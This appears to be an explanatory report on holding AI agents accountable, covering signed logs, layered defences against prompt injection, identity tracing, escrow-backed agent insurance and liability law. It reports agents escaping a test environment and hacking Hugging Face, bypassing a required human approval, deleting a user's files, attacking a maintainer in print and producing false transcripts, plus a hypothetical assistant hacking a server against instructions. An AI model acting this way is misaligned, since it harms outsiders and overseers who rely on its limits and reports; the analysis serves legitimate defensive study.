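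Logs can also fail to match when both companies are honest. Two companies that hash the same order will get different codes if one of them adds a space after a comma. Liu and Yu's prototype avoids this by using its own fixed format rather than the full public standard, so another company's software might still hash the same record differently. Otsuka and colleagues say that even inside one company, agents' calls often end up in separate logs for each tool, with no common trail back to the user's request.

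### Four layers that block and one that records

Signed identity can also support prevention, because a system can allow or refuse a request based on who signed it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) combines four layers of preventive checks with a fifth layer that only keeps records. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges that authority's public key with its partners, so they need no common authority above them.

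Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contact. In one attack, Organisation 1's agent asked Organisation 2 to mark a student as graduated. Without ATI, Organisation 2's agent saved the change. With ATI, the request passed the checks on identity, trust and configuration, but the policy layer blocked the change when the agent tried to write it. The policy rules allow outside organisations to read Organisation 2's records but never to alter them.

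| Layer | What it checks | Attacks stopped once added |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 43% |
| Identity | The request carries a valid signature from the agent's key | 49% |
| Trust | A partner's authority vouches for the agent, and the certificate is current | 61% |
| Attestation | The agent's model, tools and standing instructions are the approved ones | 76% |
| Policy | This caller may make this tool call | 84% |
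| Accountability | Nothing; it signs and logs allowed actions | Blocks nothing |

Attestation can detect when someone replaces an agent's model with another. A signature cannot, because the key and certificate stay the same. In Nguyen and Husain's trials, this attack always succeeded until they added attestation, which stopped it every time. The check depends on an accurate report from the computer that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that computer could get round it.

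Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with ATI (92%) as without it (91%). The attack totals are less reliable because, for three of the 14 kinds of attack, Nguyen and Husain filled in some values from how the checks work instead of running the trials. On the other 11, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80% with ATI. The attacks involved only two of the eight organisations, and all eight ran in a single process. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini. Prompt injection was stopped in about half the trials with or without ATI's layers, which made no difference because the requests came from properly identified agents.

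The blocking layers also let through what Nguyen and Husain call collusion, in which a single request combines a student's financial-aid data from one office and grades from another into a profile. Each read is permitted, and a legitimate task may need both. The attack failed in 31% of trials without ATI and 32% with all four blocking layers. However, the log flags any request that reads private data from two or more offices for a person to review.

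This approach leaves the checking until after the event, as hospitals do. The log also flags honest requests of the same kind, so if one in 200 flagged requests is malicious, reviewers will read 199 harmless ones for each malicious one. By the time they find it, somebody already has the student's data. The rule also applies to one request at a time, so a careful attacker could avoid being flagged by asking each office separately.

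ATI's log has two weaknesses. It reveals edits and deletions in the middle, but not the removal of the latest entries, because nothing records how long the log should be. Someone who steals the organisation's signing key can also write a complete false history with valid signatures. An outside witness that keeps the latest checkpoint could expose both kinds of tampering, and Nguyen and Husain mention this as a possible improvement.

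### Tracing a principal without naming it to everyone

The more reliably records identify people, the more they threaten privacy. If every agent carried its owner's name, every shop it visited could add to a profile of that person. Nguyen and Husain warn that certificates and logs can also reveal which organisations work together. The chain of records for the motor, for example, would show the food company which carrier its supplier uses. Storing hashes instead of text helps only partly, because if a message is predictable except for the price, someone can hash it with every likely price and see which result matches the stored hash.

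He and colleagues describe a system, built for China's national agent-identity layer, that is meant to allow tracing without showing the owner's name to any business. Members of the organisations behind the system wrote the paper before a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no results from actual use.

He and colleagues argue that other forms of accountability leave some victims without a remedy. With transparency, people may be able to watch an anonymous agent in detail but still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation can warn future customers, but it doesn't compensate those the agent has already harmed. Prevention will miss some harmful actions however good it is. They regard all of these as useful, but say that the remaining harms need a dependable way to trace the action to a legal person.

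They provide that path through split-knowledge binding, which divides the information between two government bodies. A user first proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends the State Information Center a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name. The centre links the reference number to the agent's public key and issues a credential. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that it belongs to a verified person, and the service keeps the proof.

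| Who | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The service that the agent called | Proof that this agent made the call | The reference number and the name |
| State Information Center | The agent's key and the reference number | The name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the name | Any knowledge of the agent |

To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the centre to hand over the reference number. It then orders the ministry to reveal the name behind that number, so only the authority can link the agent to the name.

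This split protects against businesses, and against a data leak or a dishonest employee at either body. It offers little protection against the state, which controls both bodies. Only law and policy prevent an improper request, since the software would not block one. The system does not notify the person traced. Nobody can audit a whole trace, because joining the two bodies' logs would reveal what the split conceals.

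He and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They concede that a cryptographic scheme in which several key holders must cooperate to recover a name would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint the key holders. They consider a system like theirs defensible only where private companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and courts actually restrain the tracing authority. They decline to say whether China meets these conditions, so a reader has little reason to accept their system as a safeguard against the government.

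Hiding names also weakens other kinds of accountability. A shop that bans a badly behaved agent cannot ban its owner, who can return with a new one. The centre can block all of a person's agents at once if authorised agencies request it, but the paper does not specify how that person could appeal. A victim cannot look up who caused the harm and has to persuade the authorities to trace the agent.

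### A name that leads nowhere

Even a correct trace may not lead to anyone worth suing. A fraudster can pay someone else to pass the face check once, then link any number of agents in that person's name. The trace then leads to that person, who may have no money and may know nothing about the fraud.

No agreement obliges one country to recognise another's agent identities, so a European food company could not expect the Chinese system to identify a distributor's principal. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that trade between agents will split into the same two groups of countries.

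The effect on deterrence is easiest to see in *q*, the chance of holding an injurer liable in Shavell's model. Let *a* be the chance that records connect the action to an agent, *b* the chance that they connect the agent to its principal, and *r* the chance that a court can then reach that principal. If each is conditional on the step before,

*q* = *abr*.

A domestic supplier might have *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, which gives a *q* of about 0.68. With the same *a* and *b* but *r* = 0.3, a distributor abroad has a *q* of about 0.26. In the constructed example with two types of company, a light safety standard was enough only while *q* stayed above about 0.33. Perfect records would raise the foreign distributor's *q* only to 0.30, so better signatures could not make the light standard sufficient. The food company would need stricter checks before the deal, or a deposit from the distributor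 that a program pays out on proof of a violation.

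## Agent insurance backed by money held in escrow

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed verifiable agent insurance, which is based on a deposit of this kind. The provider, the company that builds and runs an agent, promises that the agent will not break certain rules and deposits money to back each promise. If a record of the agent's actions shows that it broke a rule, a program pays the user. The provider stakes its own money, as a tenant does with a deposit. Despite the name, no insurer pools the risks of many customers.

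### From promise to payout

The paper's example is an email assistant whose provider promises the assistant will write only to people on a list. The promise has four parts. The rule, φ, is a program that reads the recorded actions *T* and returns "satisfied" or "violated". Its settings, θ, name the email tool, the field that holds the recipient, and the permitted addresses, for example only alice@example.com. The payout, *p*, is 0.1 ether (a digital currency), or about $300 at $3,000 per ether. The reserve starts at 1 ether, enough for ten payouts.

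The provider deposits the reserve in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy, so no single party can quietly rewrite it. The contract stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so if the assistant emails a stranger, the provider cannot add the stranger to the list afterwards and say that the email was allowed.

The software that carries out the agent's tool calls includes code that records each call's tool, arguments and result, along with any permission the user gave. Permission covers only the exact call, so approval of one message to Alice does not cover a reworded one. After every record, the code signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user. By default, it also writes a hash to the blockchain after ten new records or 30 seconds, and another when the session ends. The log itself stays with the provider because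 it may contain private email.

A user who discovers that the agent emailed a stranger files a claim and posts a bond. The contract sets aside 0.1 ether, and the provider has three days to send the log and settings to an independent verifier. The verifier checks them against the hashes and runs the rule. If the result is "violated", the contract pays the user the 0.1 ether and returns the bond. If it is "satisfied", the 0.1 ether goes back to the reserve and the provider keeps the bond.

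If the provider does not deliver the log, or the log does not match its hashes, the user wins the claim. The provider holds the only full copy, so without this rule, deleting the log could be the easiest way to defeat a claim. The provider also bears the loss when a log disappears by accident, for instance in a crash, because it can prevent such accidents better than the user can. A payout therefore doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved.

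Hua and colleagues filed 16 test claims on a live blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden file change from the log before writing any hash to the blockchain. The claim that included the user's signed hash succeeded, but the one without it failed because the shortened log was consistent with everything on the blockchain.

The scheme's fees came to less than a cent per session, and filing a claim cost about half a cent. Recording with signed hashes added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call.

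### What the rules caught and missed

Hua and colleagues tested the rules on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the prompt injection test used for Progent and CaMeL, they counted each successful attack as a violation. τ³-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, with written policies such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking. ClawsBench sets office tasks in simulated email, file and chat services. τ³-bench and ClawsBench did not record which policies an agent had broken, so three language models labelled 388 runs by majority vote. Two people checked 30 runs from each of these benchmarks, and their labels matched the models' on 27 and 24 runs respectively.

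| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected from ordinary records | Detected with added records | False alarms, ordinary and added records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 with either |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 and 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%), using AgentDojo's ordinary result | 20 (6.7%) and 22 (7.4%) of 298 |

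AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violations and most of the successes. On the other two benchmarks, the rules detected only 52 of 282 violations from ordinary records. Some of the AgentDojo promises also look easier to write than a real provider's would be. Nineteen of them list permitted destinations, which requires no knowledge of the attack, but the paper also describes one that forbids messages containing the attacker's specific phishing link. The ClawsBench figure is weak evidence because the benchmark may contain many more than eight violations. In the sample of 30, people found five, and the language models had labelled only one of those.

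Most of the misses occurred because customers gave approval in free text, such as "yes, go ahead", and no simple program can tell exactly what that covers. Hua and colleagues therefore gave the τ³-bench agents a tool for requesting approval of one exact action, which leaves a structured record. Promises checked against these records detected violations in 136 runs. In 81 of the runs still missed, the verifier would have had to judge whether the agent got its statements from the customer or its tools, or made them up. Another 17 depended on whether the agent should have handled the request at all.

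Free text also caused 15 of the 22 false alarms. In one run, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address. The rule flagged the email because her address was not in the structured list of recipients. The other seven came from reading a policy too literally. For example, a user asked an agent to share a named file with someone outside the company, and the rule flagged this because the agent had not opened the file first.

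### When violations are rare

About 70% of the runs in this evaluation contained a violation. A provider whose agent did that badly would soon have no customers, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of 1,000 runs contain one. With ordinary records, the rules would flag

0.636 × 50 ≈ 32 runs with a violation and 0.067 × 950 ≈ 64 clean runs.

Only a third of the flags would be right, compared with 96% in the evaluation. With the added records, the figures are about 40 and 70, which is hardly better.

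These false alarms cost the provider money, because the verifier runs the same rule on the same log and gets the same result. If users file on every flag and each flagged run brings one payout, all 96 claims succeed and the payouts total 9.6 ether, nearly ten times the reserve in the email example. Two-thirds of that money goes to users whose agent did nothing wrong, while 18 users with a real violation get nothing. Honest users would file less often, but the user who wrote to their wife could collect 0.1 ether for an email they had requested.

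The bond does not prevent this, because a user who wins gets it back. It can deter people from filing on every session without looking. Someone who did that would win *p* about 9.6% of the time and lose the bond *b* otherwise, which is profitable if

0.096*p* > 0.904*b*.

The bond therefore has to exceed about 11% of the payout. In the live test, the bond equalled the payout. But a large bond deters real victims, since about 36% of them would lose it when the rule missed the violation.

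### The rule has to come first

Verifiable agent insurance checks the agent's conduct afterwards against a rule written beforehand, so it has the same gaps as an allow-list. It covers broken promises but not the other ways an agent can do harm. Suppose the provider of the food company's purchasing agent promises that the agent will pay only approved suppliers and never more than €5,000 at a time. If an approved supplier talks the agent into a €4,000 maintenance contract that nobody wanted, the rule returns "satisfied" and the company gets nothing. Yet the company can claim if the agent pays the unknown distributor for the motor that restarts the packing line, because the rule then returns "violated".

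An allow-list that omits the distributor blocks the payment and stops the packing line. If the provider's promise is checked later instead, the payment goes through despite the omission, but the provider may owe a payout for a purchase that helped its customer.

One objection to checking later is that a program that can tell from a tool call that it breaks a promise could usually have blocked the call, as Progent does. This is true of recipient lists, payment caps and required approvals, which make up most of the promises in the paper. For these, the money in escrow mainly gives the provider a reason to install the block and lets a customer rely on it without inspecting the provider's systems. The money backs the provider's promise that prevention works, but adds little where nobody knew what to prevent.

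Hua and colleagues also reviewed nine real incidents and, in hindsight, could suggest a promise for eight. In one, OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a server meant for downloading software packages. A list of permitted destinations would not have caught this, because the server was on it. A rule that let agents read from the server but not write to it would have, if someone had thought of it beforehand. In another, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home directory with a shell command. A promise could require approval of the exact command, but the record would not show which files the command was going to delete. In the ninth incident, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They could not suggest a promise for this one because no program can decide whether an article is defamatory.

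### Honest records, provoked claims and small reserves

The design assumes that the provider installs the recording code correctly and that the agent cannot bypass it. Hua and colleagues cite the false results in the OpenAI agents' transcripts as a reason not to trust an agent's own account, but their design does not cover attacks on the recording itself. The verifier must also be honest, because its verdict determines where the escrowed money goes. A cryptographic proof could replace the verifier, but the working version relies on a trusted party.

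Ordinary insurers don't cover losses that a customer causes on purpose, but under this scheme a user can plant a prompt injection, get the assistant to email a stranger and collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because an agent should keep its provider's promises whatever anyone tells it. The payout could work as a reward for finding flaws. But the scheme limits payouts only to one per promise in each session, so a user with a reliable trick can open another session and collect again.

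The provider can use the same trick on itself. It registers as a user, makes its agent break the promise, and moves the reserve back to its own account before real victims file. Everyone can see an empty reserve on the blockchain, so a provider could do this only once before losing its reputation, but that will not deter a provider that is about to close.

Even an honest provider may set aside too little. The contract requires an initial reserve that covers only one payout, and the design gives no method for calculating how much more is needed. Once the reserve runs out, claims wait in a queue until somebody adds money. If a faulty model update broke the same promise in 1,000 sessions, the reserve of 1 ether would pay the first ten users, and the rest could collect nothing from a provider with no other assets.

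The payout is also the same whatever the loss. In one of the nine incidents, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and it sent tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A payment cap would have identified the violation, but a payout of 0.1 ether would have covered less than a thousandth of the loss.

### Bonded recourse

A related proposal, *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), tries to match the payment to the damage. Before an action, the agent's operator must state how any damage can be repaired, how whatever remains will be measured, and the most the operator will pay. In the paper's example, an agent deletes too many rows from a database. Software first restores what it can from a saved copy. The contract then pays for the rows still missing and the downtime,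 up to $1,000, from a bond of $10,000. This is close to Povey's rule that every questionable action needs a second procedure to undo it, but adds money for what that procedure cannot restore.

The scheme has to measure the damage, so it excludes leaks and transfers that nobody can reverse. It would not cover the leak of the food company's engineering drawings. Verifiable agent insurance could pay for that leak if the recipient was not on a list, but the payment would be a sum fixed before anyone knew what the drawings were worth to a competitor.

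In a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, which used invented units of harm, bonded recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair. In one set of runs, it fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of that reduction. Prevention accounted for the other 1,332, more than half, because the system admits only actions that meet its conditions for cover and so never carried out some harmful ones. An ordinary escrow account run by one company, with the same payout rules, did exactly as well, so running the escrow on a blockchain is worthwhile only if the parties don't trust whoever would hold the money.

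In the simulation, the bond of ten times the maximum payout was enough to cover eight simultaneous claims but not 16. Uncompensated harm rose about fivefold when nobody challenged exaggerated claims.

### Policies from commercial insurers

Conventional insurers have also started to cover agents. In November 2026, Cowbell, a US cyber insurer, announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents to act for them. Its triggers include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Cover starts on 1 January 2027 and can extend to misdirected transactions, runaway usage bills, and outsiders' claims for injury or property damage, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New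 Risks*.

Two of these triggers, exceeding authority and skipping an approval, depend on limits the business has set. "Unsafe output" does not, so a claims handler could accept a case that nobody had foreseen, whereas φ can only apply the rule it contains. But the customer has to wait for a decision from the party that would pay the claim. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which in the United States generally means that no state guarantee fund pays claims if the insurer fails.

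Exclusions can remove much of the cover that a broad trigger provides. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This is another allow-list, so a provider that replaced its model overnight might leave its customers without cover. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, a description that could fit almost any language model.

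Businesses can't count on their older policies to cover harm from AI agents. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has written an endorsement, CG 40 47, for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that it removes coverage for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

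Some insurers require preventive measures before they sell cover. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to obtain the AIUC-1 certificate and the insurance that comes with it. Its announcement lists no payout limit or exclusions. Such tests help an insurer set a premium, but they don't measure how each customer supervises the agent.

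The insurance available is small compared with the largest possible losses. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while specialist insurers estimate the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more. For a small firm with one purchasing agent, $50 million may be ample.

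### What an injured outsider receives

Verifiable agent insurance pays the user the provider registered before the session. If the food company's agent sent the distributor's confidential prices to a competitor, the food company could collect the payout and the distributor would get nothing. A provider might extend the design by registering known trading partners as claimants, but nobody would have registered Hugging Face before OpenAI's agents broke in. OpenAI was both provider and user in that case, so any payout would have gone from OpenAI to itself.

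An outsider may have to claim on its own insurance first. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The policy may pay for lost business and for the work of investigating the attack and restoring data. The victim's insurer then bears the cost, and the company that ran the agent pays only if somebody pursues it.

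That company's insurance may not pay for the harm. Its cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks on other businesses, and its cover for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the company itself. The victim would therefore have to show what the company did, or failed to do, that let the agent cause the harm.

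## Liability law for what agents do

A negligence claim depends mainly on showing what a company did or failed to do, because the company pays only if it took too little care. For a company that uses an AI agent, that care includes permissions, tests and approval steps.

The victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that a reasonable person could have foreseen harm of that type. Whether the defendant owed a duty depends on how closely the two were connected and whether harm was foreseeable.

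*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is an early example involving software. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot in 2022 about discounts for bereaved travellers. It told him, wrongly, that he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024, finding that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

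The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. Moffatt was the airline's customer, he had a screenshot of the answer, and the chatbot was part of the airline's website. An agent that acts on other organisations' systems can harm people who have never heard of the company behind it.

### A class at midnight

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through such a case. It reports discussions among more than 20 people from the legal community, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

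In the example, Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer much as a person does. Alice keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document with a cloud provider, Z, and lets the assistant read it. With each new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or with serious consequences. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when bookings open at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks Z's servers to get her details. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes documents belonging to strangers, some of whom lose money to identity thieves. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice, but it assumed she was asleep and the class might fill up.

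The first obstacle for Z and the strangers is showing that Y owed them a duty. Y may have been best placed to prevent the break-in, but it had no relationship with any of them. If Y owed them a duty, it might owe one to everyone whose data an agent could reach. The group's possible answer is that companies like Y release products for large-scale use and already have to fix security flaws that could hurt outsiders.

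Whether anyone breached a duty depends on what each party controlled. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and warned Y about remaining weaknesses. Y could have tested the finished assistant. The software that carried out the assistant's clicks came from a third company and worked as intended. The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She had asked the assistant to consult her, and watching it all night would have defeated its purpose. Z had taken standard security measures. If Z hadn't, a court could reduce its compensation and might make it liable to the strangers.

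American judges sometimes decide what counts as reasonable with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In its modern form, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < Δ*p* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*p* the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose Y could block its assistants from getting round access controls for €500,000 a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. If a break-in does €20 million of harm, the block prevents €800,000 of expected harm, so Y is negligent without it. If the harm is only €10 million, the block prevents €400,000 and Y may leave it out.

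The type of precaution matters too. Alice's instruction depended on the assistant obeying it. The group heard of a real agent that needed approval from the head of engineering before releasing a software fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval. A policy layer would not have relied on the assistant's obedience, so if Y could have installed one cheaply, a court could reasonably find that a request in the prompt was not enough.

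### Proving the cause

Even if somebody was careless, the victims must show that the carelessness caused their losses. Any weakness in Alice's wording probably made no difference, since the assistant ignored what she wrote. But the main evidence that it ignored her is its written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Other evidence, such as training data and program code, belongs to the defendants and would be expensive to obtain and analyse.

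The number of parties makes this worse. Suppose exactly one party was at fault, and the evidence gives a 40% chance that it was the model's developer, 35% that it was Y and 25% that it was the supplier of the clicking software. Civil courts usually require a victim to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so all three claims would fail even though one of the companies was at fault. Members of the group disagreed about how serious this problem is. Some thought courts could cope, as they do in other cases with several defendants, while others thought proof was uniquely difficult with AI agents.

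Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it happens. A company that uses a trading agent can foresee financial losses, so it may be liable even if the agent causes them by unexpectedly stealing from other accounts. In Alice's case, the defendants could argue that a cyberattack is a different type of harm from anything a booking assistant might do. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who releases one accepts that risk, but this goes too far because it would make every harm foreseeable. However, the paper appeared in May 2026, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A company releasing a similarly capable agent now would find it harder to call hacking unforeseeable.

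The group accepted that the break-in might have happened even if every party took reasonable care. Under negligence, Z and the strangers would then bear their own losses.

### What California's law removes

California has ruled out the argument that Air Canada tried. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316) added the section to the code. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. This rule stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' independence in the lawsuit over Hugging Face.

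The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Alice's case came before a Californian court, Y could not argue that the assistant acted autonomously. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a booking assistant hacking a server, but this is harder to establish than autonomy. An autonomy defence would excuse Y however careless it had been, whereas a foreseeability argument depends on what Y knew and what kind of harm occurred.

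AB 316 also applies to people who only use AI, so Alice could not blame the assistant's autonomy either. The law removes that defence but does not make anybody liable, so she would not need it if she had been careful. The law also does not help victims obtain Y's records or prove which company was at fault.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability applies even to careful defendants. An old example is the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The rule from that case covers dangerous things that escape from someone's land. Some members of the Singapore group saw a parallel with agents that behave unexpectedly, but others hesitated to call agents dangerous. The comparison fits OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test environment, better than Alice's assistant, which Y deliberately released to the public.

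Product liability is usually narrower, because the victim has to prove that a product was defective. US courts have begun to apply it to AI. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses caused by AI, and IMDA's group warned against extending them without further study.

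The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country is late, victims there may have to rely on its older rules, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

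A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can contest these presumptions. It can generally also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This could become a common defence for manufacturers of agents that behave in new ways.

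These rules would solve much of the problem of proof, but the directive covers only some losses. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. If Alice's case happened in the EU, Z could not claim because it is a company. If the assistant had deleted a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim the cost of restoring them. A stranger who lost savings to an identity thief would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or national negligence rules.

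The Singapore group considered a broader arrangement in which the model's developer, the assistant's provider and any company deploying it would share strict liability. Victims could claim from any of them, and the companies would divide the compensation among themselves afterwards. The three companies in the earlier calculation would then have to argue about the 40%, 35% and 25% split at their own expense. To speed up payment, the law could name one company to compensate victims first. The group found it hard to choose that company, because the one with the most money may have had little control over what happened.

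### A hacking bill for agents

Most hacking laws require intentional or knowing conduct, and Dickinson Wright points out that this state of mind is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into anything. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Paul Ohm made a similar point at a Senate hearing. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would address this problem by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

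According to MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and the federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

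The operator test is hard to apply because recklessness is a state of mind. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway, and it is unclear what this means for software. 葉 describes the test differently, as requiring the operator to know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under the first version, Alice might be liable if a court considered her assistant's conduct reckless, because she knowingly ran it. Under the other two, she would almost certainly not be liable.

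Judges disagreed about this kind of question in *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case that IMDA discusses. A glitch had made trading programs exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the result as a mistake. The majority's approach works poorly for a language model, which may do things that its programmers never considered. A court could adapt the dissent's approach and ask whether a person who did what the agent did would have been reckless.

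The developer test avoids this difficulty because it concerns only what people at the company knew and did. It resembles negligence but carries criminal penalties. A developer that has run its models through hacking exercises like ExploitGym knows what they can do. Requiring actual knowledge would give developers a reason to avoid such exercises, but the words "had reason to know" make deliberate ignorance a poor defence. In Alice's case, the model's developer could be liable if its safeguards were inadequate, and so could Y if the bill counts it as a developer.

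Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November 2026. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley said in his press release only that they had announced it. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it in the next one.

| Rule | Could Z recover its losses from the downtime? | Could the strangers recover their losses from identity theft? |
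|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if it proves all four elements; duty and causation are the hardest | Yes, but duty is harder to prove because they are further removed from Y |
| Negligence with AB 316 | Same, but no defendant can blame the assistant's autonomy | Same |
| EU directive | No, because Z is a company | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Shared strict liability, as discussed in Singapore | Yes, from any company in the group | Yes, unless the law limits how far liability extends |
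| AI Agent Accountability Act, if passed | Probably, if a company's safeguards were inadequate | Doubtful, because losses under the CFAA mainly concern harm to computers and the cost of dealing with it |

### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can also decide by contract who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Y's terms similarly warn Alice that the assistant may take unexpected actions, for which she remains responsible.

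Many software contracts also cap the provider's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the food company pays €6,000 a year for its purchasing agent, and a fault in the agent causes a loss of €200,000. Under such a cap, the provider owes at most €6,000, or 3% of the loss, so it has little reason under the contract to spend more on preventing a €200,000 loss than a €6,000 one. Its incentives are like those of a judgment-proof injurer in Shavell's model, even if it could easily pay for the whole loss.

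The food company may also have to honour what its agent agreed to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. If the agent accepts an unwanted maintenance contract, the company may owe the distributor the full price and recover little from the agent's provider.

Z and the strangers never accepted Y's terms, so those terms cannot take away their right to sue. Contracts mainly determine who pays in the end. If Z won damages from Alice's employer, for instance because Alice had used the assistant for work, a cap on Y's liability could stop the employer from recovering the damages from Y. IMDA's group worried that every company would disclaim responsibility until the whole risk fell on end users, who understand it least.

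The law sets some limits on disclaiming liability. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restricts certain disclaimers, and the EU directive does not let manufacturers exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, an earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations". In banking, it is still unsettled who is responsible. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some US institutions are putting the liability on customers who give outside agents access to their accounts.

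Contracts can also make later review more useful. In an example from the Singapore paper, a company lets agents buy goods and has people check the purchases weekly, so it negotiates a right to cancel any purchase within a week. The food company could ask its regular suppliers for the same right. A supplier would probably charge for it, since it might have to take back goods it could have sold to someone else.

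### Would liability keep useful agents off the market?

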